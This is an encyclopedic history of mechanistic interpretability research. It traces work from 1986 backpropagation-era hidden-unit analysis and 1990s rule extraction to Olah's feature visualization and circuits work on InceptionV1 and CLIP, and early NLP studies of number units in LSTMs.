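# The History of Mechanistic Interpretability Research

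## Neural networks and early attempts to read them, 1986 to 2016

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. It is usually compared to reverse engineering, in which a programmer works out what a program's original code did from the compiled version alone. The comparison fits because nobody writes a neural network's inner workings by hand. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure then sets millions or billions of numbers.

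Researchers were already reading the hidden parts of trained networks in 1986, when backpropagation, the standard training method, became widely known. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, later coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a particular style of work on image models.

### Networks, activations and directions

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, also called neurons. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function:

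activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

In the networks of the 1980s, f was usually an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a strongly negative total left the unit off and a strongly positive one turned it on. The output of f is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The first layer holds the network's input and the last holds its answer. The layers between them are called hidden because the task does not specify what their units should do.

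*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the procedure that made training neural networks practical. A forward pass computes the network's output, which is compared with the desired output to measure the error. A backward pass then calculates, layer by layer, how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The procedure adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the cycle.

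Modern language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. That running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: for the current token, a head computes a score for that token and each earlier one, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and brings over a mixture of information from those tokens in those proportions. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") then processes each token's vector separately, through a set of neurons like those above. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer changes the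 vector x as follows:

x′ = x + the sum of the attention heads' outputs

x″ = x′ + W_out · f(W_in · x′ + b)

W_in and W_out are tables of weights, and the values of f(W_in · x′ + b) are the activations of the MLP neurons. After the last layer, another table of weights converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

The activations of a layer with n neurons form a list of n numbers, which is also a point in n-dimensional space. Researchers can therefore look for meaning in directions as well as in single neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for "the image contains a curve". The strength of that property is the dot product, 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A single neuron is the special case in which the direction points along one axis, such as (1, 0). Researchers use the word "feature" for a property that a network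 represents, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka formally define a feature as a direction in activation space. It is convenient when each feature has its own neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

### Hidden units in the 1980s

The backpropagation paper completely explains one of its networks. The network has six input units, each on or off, two hidden units, and an output unit that should come on only when the input pattern is symmetrical about its middle. Training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible inputs. Afterward, the weights into one hidden unit were about 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Weights at mirror positions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical pattern add up to zero, and a negative bias keeps the hidden unit off. The three sizes are in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the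 eight possible patterns on one side of the middle gives a different sum, and no asymmetrical pattern can cancel to zero.

The other hidden unit has nearly the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetry turns on one of the two. That unit's weight of −8.8 to the output unit outweighs the output unit's bias of 6.4 and switches the output unit off. This explanation accounts for every weight and bias in the network, and a reader can check it by hand, but few later networks were small enough to check this way.

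A second example in the same paper, which Hinton (1986) treated at length in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, had a more typical difficulty. Hinton began with two opposed ideas of how a network might hold concepts. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit. In a distributed representation, as Hinton (1986) defined it in a book chapter the same year, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each concept, and each unit helps represent many concepts. Distributed representations are attractive for learning because, if similar concepts have similar patterns, what the network learns about one carries over to the other. Earlier demonstrations had relied on an experimenter to pick suitably similar patterns in advance, but Hinton wanted the network to find them through training.

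The task used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and twelve people each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to produce the right person or people. The input encoding was local, with one unit for each of the 24 people, so it contained no information about which people were alike. Those 24 units fed into only six hidden units. Because each person had a separate input unit, the 24 weights into each hidden unit showed directly which people activated it.

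Hinton read three of the six units this way. One separated the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had given the network these categories. None of the six encoded sex, which looked odd until Hinton noticed that each of the twelve relationship words already fixes the sex of the answer. One of the units that encoded relationships encoded sex instead.

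Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees. It got all four remaining facts right in one run and three in another, which is encouraging but amounts to only eight test cases. Two details of the method recur in later research. Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, partly so that useless weights would fade and the rest would be easier to read. To avoid arguing over whether the network really understood a word like "old", he also proposed to specify only the set of people for whom a unit was active, which left the English label as the researcher's gloss on that set.

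Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, used the same training method to build NETtalk, a network that converts spelling into speech sounds. It took in seven letters at a time through 203 input units and predicted the sound of the middle letter, using 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights and biases. About a fifth of the hidden units were strongly active for any given input. A few had an obvious role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one regularity in how letters map to sounds.

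Reading units one by one therefore explained the network poorly, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg analyzed the layer as a whole. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, they calculated the average activation of each of the 80 units, which gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. They then used hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest points into groups and the closest groups into larger ones until they form a single tree. The deepest split in the tree separated vowels from consonants. Below it, vowels grouped mainly by letter and consonants more by sound. Three networks that started from different random weights ended with completely different weights but produced much the same tree. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not match individual units across networks, and concluded that the stable properties lay in groups of units.

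The abstract of a follow-up analysis, *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, reports that the vowels were also arranged by tongue height and place of articulation, although the encoding of the sounds did not include such features. The network's mistakes followed the same pattern. But the analysis also found that simple correspondences between vowel sounds and their spellings already contained much of this structure. An orderly arrangement inside a network can therefore reflect patterns in the training data that are easy to find without a network.

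Jeffrey Elman applied similar tools to networks that process sequences. In a simple recurrent network, the hidden layer receives the current word and a copy of its own previous activations, which serves as a memory. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained one to predict the next word in 10,000 artificial sentences of two or three words, with a vocabulary of 29. Each word was represented by an arbitrary code that gave no information about its grammar or meaning. Clustering the average hidden activations for each word produced a tree that separated nouns from verbs. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into humans and animals.

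Tony Plate pointed out a potential problem with this procedure. Hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category follow similar words, so the averages for two nouns could be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman reported the warning in a footnote and repeated the clustering on all of the roughly 27,000 individual occurrences, none of which fell in a branch belonging to a different word. This ruled out the averaging problem, but running the same analysis on an untrained network would have tested more directly what learning contributed.

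Elman's next study, *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), moved from categories to directions. It used sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats", in which the network has to keep track of a plural subject across a singular noun and verb. Elman applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to the 70-unit hidden layer. The second such direction tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. For the sentences "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the hidden states stayed apart along that direction throughout the identical relative clause and came together after the main verb. Other directions separated verbs by whether they take an object and marked how deeply a clause was nested, though the encoding became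 unreliable after about three levels. Elman saw no reason for the interesting directions to line up with individual units, and took this mismatch to be what "distributed" means. The idea of a feature as a direction was therefore in print by 1991, with an example of a direction that tracked something the network needed for its task. Elman did not test whether altering the activation along that direction changed the predicted verb.

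### Rule extraction in the 1990s

These studies depended on a researcher who knew what to look for in one domain. According to Baron's *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, this is why others sought a more general kind of output, such as the rules of an expert system. They also had a practical motive. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some way to explain their outputs. A doctor or an engineer could check an if-then rule but could do little with a table of weights.

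The procedure of Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, shows how such methods worked. It starts with rules that experts already believe, converts them into a network by setting the weights accordingly, and trains the network on examples so that the data can correct the experts. The last stage turns the corrected network back into rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". For each unit, the method

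1. sorts the incoming weights into groups of similar size;
2. replaces every weight in a group by the group's average;
3. deletes any group too weak to affect whether the unit comes on;
4. retrains the biases, with the weights held fixed, to repair the damage;
5. writes the unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with a threshold, and simplifies the rule where it can.

For example, a unit might have incoming weights of 4.1, 4.0, 4.0, 3.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and come on when its total exceeds 9. The weights fall into two groups, with averages of 4.0 and 0.15. Two strong inputs total 8.0 and three total 12.0, so the two weak inputs, which together add at most 0.3, cannot change whether the unit comes on. The method drops them, leaving the rule "at least three of these four conditions". In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik reported that, in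 tests on molecular biology problems, the extracted rules came close to the network's accuracy and beat rules from a system that refined the symbolic rules directly.

This worked because the network was initially built from a set of rules. Its hidden units already had names, its weights started out in a few groups, and its units were close to fully on or fully off. Ordinary training from random weights does not guarantee any of these properties. A more general method searches for combinations of inputs that turn a unit on, but 20 on-off inputs have about a million combinations, and each further input doubles the number. Where the representation is distributed, even a correct rule about hidden units 17 and 42 explains little to anyone who does not know what those units represent.

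Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, addressed that last case with validity interval analysis. This method assigns each unit a range of allowed activations, assumes that a proposed rule is false, and narrows the ranges through the layers. If the ranges become contradictory, the rule holds. The resulting rules connect inputs to outputs, so the hidden units don't need to be labeled, but the rules don't explain what those units do. *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* went further in the same direction. Its algorithm, TREPAN, queries a network and builds a decision tree that gives matching answers. The paper presents the method as more general than earlier ones and able to handle large networks and many inputs. The method gained this generality by ignoring the weights and hidden units, so a tree may agree with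 a network on nearly every case while computing its answers differently.

Researchers in this area developed a vocabulary for judging explanations. *Understanding the data*, an online overview, compares methods partly by fidelity, which is how well the rules agree with the network they came from, and by "translucency", which concerns whether a method analyses individual units. In 1998, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues observed in *Truth will come to light* that most techniques still aimed to extract rules from plain feedforward networks. Rules over named inputs suited medical records and DNA positions, but they were much less useful for images, where the inputs are pixels and a single pixel means nothing by itself.

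### Pictures from deep networks

Interest in the units themselves revived when networks with many layers began to do well on images. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) proposed activation maximization. The researcher freezes the network's weights and adjusts an image's pixels to raise the activation of one chosen unit, while keeping the overall size of the pixel values fixed. The result is a synthetic picture of what the unit responds to most. A simpler alternative was to run a large set of real images through the network and look at the few that activated the unit most strongly.

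The best-known result of this period was a neuron that responded to cat faces. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a network with about a billion connections on ten million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos. They then searched it for neurons that could distinguish particular objects from other images. The best neuron for human faces classified 81.7% of test images correctly, where always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%. The best one for cat faces reached 74.8%, and the image that activated it most strongly, a blurry cat, appeared in newspapers. Both neurons performed well above chance, but the cat neuron was far from a reliable detector, and finding the best neuron among many reveals little about what the others do.

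In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined networks that apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. They ran a single activation backwards through the layers to show which parts of an image had caused it. Early layers responded to edges and colours, middle layers to textures, and later ones to things like dog faces. Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to find flaws in the first layers of AlexNet, the network whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet competition had started the deep learning boom. They improved its accuracy by making the detectors smaller and more closely spaced.

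Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced saliency maps, which explain a network's output rather than a hidden unit. Backpropagation computes how much the score for "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Plotting the size of that change for every pixel gives a heat map, usually brightest around the dog. Many variants followed, and for years they were the dominant way to explain image classifiers. A saliency map shows which pixels matter in one image, but not what the network computes from them. Some variants did not reliably show even which pixels matter. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced trained weights with random ones and found that certain methods still drew nearly the same map, because they were in effect tracing edges in the picture.

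In 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, then at Google, published *Inceptionism*, a blog post about a technique that soon became known as DeepDream. It repeatedly changes a photograph to strengthen the activations already present in a chosen layer, so that a cloud that faintly resembles a dog turns into one. The public took it up as art. It also had diagnostic value because images optimized for "dumbbell" included muscular arms, which suggested that the network had not learned to separate dumbbells from the people lifting them. Olah and others later refined this kind of optimization into a systematic research tool.

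### Are neurons special?

All the work on single units assumed that a unit is a sensible thing to look at. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the assumption. They write φ(x) for the activations that an image x produces in some layer. The usual method looks for the images x that maximize

⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

where eᵢ is the axis belonging to neuron i, so that the product is just that neuron's activation. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction v and looked at the images that maximized ⟨φ(x), v⟩. On a network for handwritten digits, one neuron's top images shared a rounded lower stroke, and those of one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The same held for AlexNet on photographs: both kinds of direction produced rows of images that seemed to belong together. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space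 of activations as a whole, and that its axes have no special status. The same paper introduced adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people cannot see the change and yet misclassified by the network.

If the conclusion is right, researchers found a cat neuron only because of where they happened to look. But the evidence is weaker than the claim. Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows of images by eye, with no score for how well they matched, and looked only at the very top of each ranking. Images close together in activation space tend to resemble one another, so the top images for almost any direction will look like a coherent group. The researchers acknowledged that their analysis does not explain behaviour on the rest of the inputs.

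Four years later, a more quantitative test reached the opposite conclusion. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) scored each unit by how well the image regions that activated it overlapped, across a whole dataset, with regions that people had labelled with a concept such as "head" or "car". The scores fell significantly when random rotations were applied to AlexNet's activations. A rotation keeps all the information and changes only the axes, so the scores should have stayed the same if neurons were arbitrary directions. One comparison also suggests how Szegedy and colleagues could have reached their view. Judged by its top images, a mixed direction looked like a highly consistent head detector, but it matched heads less well over the full dataset. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) accepted the finding that units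 match concepts more closely than random directions do. Network Dissection's scoring can match units only to concepts that people have labelled.

Neurons can align with concepts better than chance and still mix them a good deal. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) produced several pictures for each neuron, each starting from the average of a different group of images that activated it. For neurons in AlexNet's output layer, which represent labels such as "restaurant" or "ostrich", the pictures were varied but related. In the two fully connected layers before it, many neurons responded to a variety of concepts, and for one of them optimization repeatedly produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. In 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether neurons or some other set of directions were the better unit of analysis.

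The larger task was to explain how a network's weights produced the features that researchers found. Zeiler and Fergus showed that a late unit in an image classifier responded to dog faces, but not which earlier units detected the snout and ears or how the weights combined them. Elman could follow grammatical number along a direction in a network's activations, but he did not explain how the weights kept it there until the verb arrived. The symmetry network of 1986 had been explained in this way, with each weight assigned a role in an algorithm, but it had only two hidden units. AlexNet had around 60 million weights, and in 2016 nobody had a method for finding the parts of it that worked together.

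## Feature visualization, Distill and the first circuits, 2017 to 2021

Between 2017 and 2021, Chris Olah and a small group of colleagues, first at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, developed such a method by concentrating on a single network, InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet). Google researchers had built this image classifier in 2014 and trained it on the ImageNet photographs. It has around 10,000 distinct neurons, each of which applies one pattern detector at every position in an image. An article in Distill, the online journal where the group published, described this number as large but within reach of a group effort.

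In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared a convolutional neural network (CNN) to a program whose variables have all lost their names. A reader cannot interpret the weight between two neurons without knowing what those neurons detect. The group therefore first had to identify what the neurons detected, and it began by improving its feature visualizations.

### Making the pictures readable

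Activation maximization was eight years old when Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explained how to make it work reliably. Starting from random noise, the method changes an image x step by step to increase

a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. R(x) might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The researcher can also replace a(x) with the total activation of one detector across all positions, or with the network's score for a class such as "dog".

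Without any penalty or other constraint, the result is mostly high-frequency noise that activates the neuron strongly and looks like nothing. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought these patterns were closely related to adversarial examples. They sorted the remedies into three families:

- Frequency penalties discourage fine-grained noise directly, but they also discourage real edges.
- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step. A noise pattern that depends on the exact position of every pixel stops working after a small shift, while a picture of an eye still works.
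- Learned priors use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. They give the most photographic pictures, but a viewer cannot easily tell which parts came from the network under study and which from the second model.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used small transformations and a change of coordinates to make most of their own pictures. They represented the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves instead of separate pixels, and rescaled the waves so that fine ones did not dominate. Each picture took 2,560 steps, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%. The change of coordinates clearly helped, but the researchers could not tell whether it only sped up the search or also led to different images.

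A clear picture of what activates a neuron can still mislead. One neuron's picture showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several pictures at once and optimized them to differ, some had no eyes but all showed fur, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur. Pictures for another neuron showed cats, foxes and cars. Later experiments tested how well such pictures help people predict what a neuron does.

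*Feature Visualization* also addressed the dispute over whether neurons are special. Random directions in activation space often produced interpretable images, but less often than neurons did. This result partly agreed with both Szegedy's group and the Network Dissection study. The three researchers wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions.

### Distill and the move to OpenAI

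*Feature Visualization* appeared in Distill, a volunteer-run journal that Olah had helped found. Its articles were web pages with interactive diagrams, which conventional journals could not print. The editors said in an update, Distill (2018), that the journal's main service was to legitimize non-traditional research artifacts. They sometimes spent more than 50 hours helping with a single early article. They also published their own work in the journal, so Distill had to bring in independent editors to handle conflicts of interest. Ian Goodfellow, a machine learning researcher who was not an author of the paper, managed the review of *Feature Visualization*.

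The next article, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined the pictures with other techniques. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced it together with Lucid, a free software library, and notebooks that let readers reproduce the pictures by clicking a button. The article labeled each neuron with its picture, so readers could see what a layer had detected in a photograph instead of reading a list of numbers. *Activation Atlases*, published in 2019, extended the idea from single neurons to combinations of neurons. It averaged similar activations from many images, made a picture of each average and arranged the pictures on a map.

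Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018. By 2020 he led OpenAI's Clarity team, with Ludwig Schubert, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov. In March of that year they opened the Circuits thread on Distill, a running collection of short articles on individual features and circuits, with room for outside criticism. Contributors coordinated the work in a public chat channel. Olah counted more than 300 members in 2020, of whom about 20 were active and about 10 were researchers with their own circuits projects. Under the thread's rules, its previous authors chose new articles, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. This process made publication quick but was a weaker check than ordinary peer review.

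### Three claims about neural networks

The opening essay of the thread proposed that researchers should study networks as biologists study cells. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, modelled their argument on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology and the third was badly wrong. The essay presented its own three claims as speculative in the same spirit:

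1. **Features.** "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." They correspond to directions in activation space, and often to single neurons. Researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand. A circuit is a part of the network made up of some features and the weights between them.
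3. **Universality.** "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

The first claim was contentious in 2020. Some researchers took meaningful neurons for granted, while others thought that image classifiers mainly detected texture, or that apparently meaningful neurons were misread. Olah and colleagues replied with examples, including some they had not expected, such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These looked mysterious at first, but they make sense as a way to find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background.

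The essay had only what its authors called anecdotal evidence for universality. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors appeared in four image classifiers with different designs, and a few simple features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places. This was suggestive for early layers, where the features are simple, but it did not test later layers or whole circuits. The research program also depended less on universality than on the other two claims. If universality were false, the research could continue, but researchers would have to study each important model separately.

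### A car detector and its weights

One circuit in *Zoom In* ends in a neuron that detects cars, in a fairly late layer called mixed4c. The neuron draws on earlier ones that detect windows and wheels. Each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, so the same input can excite the neuron in one place and inhibit it in another. Windows excite the car neuron near the top of the grid, and wheels excite it near the bottom.

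A simplified version with made-up weights shows how this works. Suppose the grid has only a top and a bottom position. A window adds 2 at the top and −1 at the bottom, a wheel adds −1 at the top and 2 at the bottom, and the bias is −3. InceptionV1's neurons turn any negative total into zero, so the results are:

- windows above wheels: 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the neuron is active;
- wheels above windows: −1 − 1 − 3 = −5, and it is off;
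- windows alone, at the top: 2 − 3 = −1, and it is off.

The weights therefore encode a rough description of a car, which researchers can read once they have labeled the inputs. Earlier work on image classifiers did not include this step.

Other circuits were more elaborate. InceptionV1 has separate pathways, spanning several layers, for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to either one. Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. An edit like this is a stricter test of an explanation than a matching set of pictures, because the researcher has to predict a change in the network's behaviour.

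### Cars stored in dog neurons

Olah and colleagues then followed the car neuron's output into the next layer. Oddly, it connected to a number of neurons that seemed mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, and the layer had no dedicated car detector.

They called this superposition. A layer with n neurons can have at most n exactly perpendicular directions, and features along perpendicular directions do not interfere with each other. But the number of nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere only a little, grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each one across several. The interference does little harm as long as the features that share neurons rarely occur together. Few photographs contain both cars and dogs, for example, so a later layer can usually separate the two.

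Polysemantic neurons were already a familiar obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight has to serve 25 possible connections. The car circuit suggested that such neurons arise because mixing features saves neurons. InceptionV1 already had a clean car neuron and then mixed its signal into others, which is good evidence that the mixture was not simply a failure to tell cars from dogs. But the essay did not show that saving neurons was the cause, and it based the idea on a single well-described circuit. Cammarata, the essay's second author, interpreted the same example differently in 2026.

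### Seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors

The group chose its most detailed case to persuade sceptics. Curve detectors are simple enough to test with drawings, but more complex than the edge detectors that everyone accepted. Olah and colleagues listed seven arguments that such a neuron really detects curves, and proposed the list as a general toolkit:

1. Feature visualization reliably produces curves.
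2. The photographs that activate the neuron most contain curves at the expected angle.
3. Artificial drawings of curves activate it, while straight lines and sharp corners do not do so strongly.
4. As a photograph of a curve rotates, one detector fades and the next in the family takes over.
5. The weights into the neuron amount to a method for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons that use it detect things with curves, such as circles and spirals.
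7. A person who writes new weights by hand, following the explanation, gets a working curve detector.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran the first four tests on a family of ten neurons in one layer. They examined neuron 379 most closely. It was active for about 11% of the image patches in the dataset. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The neuron's activations separated these categories well, and the strongest came almost entirely from curves. Some simple drawings raised activations in the family to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs.

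The results were less clear for weak activations, which are far more common. Most of the patches that Cammarata labelled as curves produced a weak activation or none, partly because of labelling errors, the researchers thought. They therefore did not publish a precision-recall curve, the standard summary of how many curves a detector finds and how often it is wrong. Instead, they weighted each activation by its size and frequency. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. They attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and showed that the weights had picked out subtle curves in many of these patches. The evidence strongly supports the claim that a curve is present when the neuron is very active, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the neuron does nothing else. Even this well-understood neuron was fragile,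 since tiny changes to a drawing could move its activation by several standard deviations.

The ten neurons did not cover every angle evenly. Cammarata and colleagues found that neurons that respond to curves at two angles partly filled some of the gaps. Later, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into simpler features. This method revealed additional curve detectors in the gaps, which could not have been found by examining single neurons.

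The seventh test was the strongest. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traced the ten neurons back to the pixels. The first layers detect edges, later layers combine edges into lines and gentle curves, and the final layer combines those into full curve detectors. At each stage, positive weights run along the shape of the target curve, so a detector adds up evidence from short segments that point in the right direction. Curves that point in the opposite direction reduce its activation. The ten detectors use rotated copies of nearly the same weights, which the group called equivariance, so an explanation of one mostly explains the others.

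To check this account, the researchers wrote a small Python program that set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, without copying the trained weights. The artificial detectors responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, over a range of sizes and angles, but handled changes in colour and texture less well. The reconstruction shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves, but the role of the many small leftover weights in InceptionV1 remains unclear.

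Progress was also slow. The group had expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. By mid-2020, Olah estimated that it understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", including around 80% of those in the early layers. He added that no one yet fully understood any non-trivial neural network.

### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

In 2021 the team applied its tools to CLIP, a newer model that OpenAI had announced that January and trained to match images with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) studied the part of CLIP that processes images and found that some of its neurons responded to an idea in whatever form it appeared. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* compared one of them, the "Spider-Man" neuron, to a neuron in the human brain that responds to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. According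 to Fortune (2021), the Spider-Man neuron responded to a person in the costume and to the word "spider", and another neuron responded to the colour yellow and to the words "banana" and "lemon".

The same sensitivity to text made CLIP easy to fool. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod. Better-worded candidate captions reduced such errors, so the original wording was partly responsible. The neurons also reflected unpleasant associations in the training data. For example, a neuron for terrorism responded to images of the Middle East.

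The study found abstract features in CLIP, a much more capable model than InceptionV1, but explained less about how the weights produced them. Goh's team also could not trace some of CLIP's abilities. The model often recognized photographs of San Francisco, but they found neither a San Francisco neuron nor a simple combination of neurons such as "California" and "city".

### Why "mechanistic"

The Circuits thread also gave the field its name. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first public use of "mechanistic" in this sense to *Zoom In* in their paper *Mechanistic?* (2024). A note on contributions in *Zoom In* describes Olah's attempts to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". Olah has confirmed that he chose the word to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps.

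Saliency maps were still the usual way to explain image classifiers, but confidence in them was falling, partly because some had failed a 2018 test in which Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's weights. An account of a circuit, by contrast, describes the weights themselves, so researchers can prove it wrong by editing them. Olah and colleagues accepted that this rigour narrowed their claims, since a statement about one small circuit covers far less than one about the whole model. They hoped that researchers could eventually build the larger statements out of the smaller ones.

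Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new in computer vision, but they point out that language model researchers were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods.

### Departures and the end of Distill

Distill published the last articles in the Circuits thread in early 2021. By then Olah and others involved in it were leaving OpenAI for the newly founded Anthropic and turning from image classifiers to language models.

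On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely. They had founded the journal on the theory that a formal venue would win academic credit for interactive articles, but they no longer believed this (Distill, 2021). They wrote that open-minded institutions valued good articles wherever they appeared, and that conservative institutions had not changed their view. They saw the main obstacle for authors as the effort and the rare mix of scientific and design skills that such articles required.

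The format had also put the editors in conflicting roles. They spent dozens of hours coaching authors and then had to accept or reject their articles. When the editors published their own articles, critics saw the journal as promoting its editors. Several volunteers had burned out, and reviews had become slow. The editors advised most authors to publish on their own websites instead. The researchers who had moved to Anthropic did so later that year, in a new series called the Transformer Circuits Thread.

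## The parallel work in language processing research, 2016 to 2024

While Olah's group was analyzing InceptionV1, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were already studying the insides of language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first focused analyses to 2016. Most examined recurrent networks, the successors of Elman's, and revisited his question of whether a network trained only to predict text had learned grammar.

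Many of these researchers struggled to find an audience at first. That changed in October 2018 with the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which drew 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups, according to its organizers (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*). That December, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) surveyed the literature, much of which tested whether networks captured the linguistic concepts that earlier NLP systems had used as features. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, gave the topic its own track.

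### Neurons and attention heads

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit turned out to track whether the text was favourable. A single cutoff on its activation classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit at 1 while the network wrote produced favourable reviews, and fixing it at −1 produced unfavourable ones, although some of the unfavourable reviews contained a favourable sentence.

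*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) looked for the individual units that track whether a subject is singular or plural. An LSTM is a recurrent network whose units have gates that control what each one stores, keeps and passes on. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the network has to retain the information that "boys" is plural past the singular noun "car". Lakretz and colleagues switched off each unit in turn and measured how often the network still gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like this one fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, about chance. Switching off unit 988 reduced accuracy by a similar amount when the subject was singular and the noun in between was plural.

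The singular unit's gates let it store the number of a singular subject, largely shut out the next noun and release the information when the verb is due. Its outgoing weights then favour singular verb forms. Another unit, which tracks the phrase between subject and verb, connects strongly to both number units. Elman had followed grammatical number along a direction without testing whether the network relied on it. This study tested that, though its result applied only to the hard sentences. When subject and verb were close together, no single unit mattered much, because many other units also carried the number of the latest noun.

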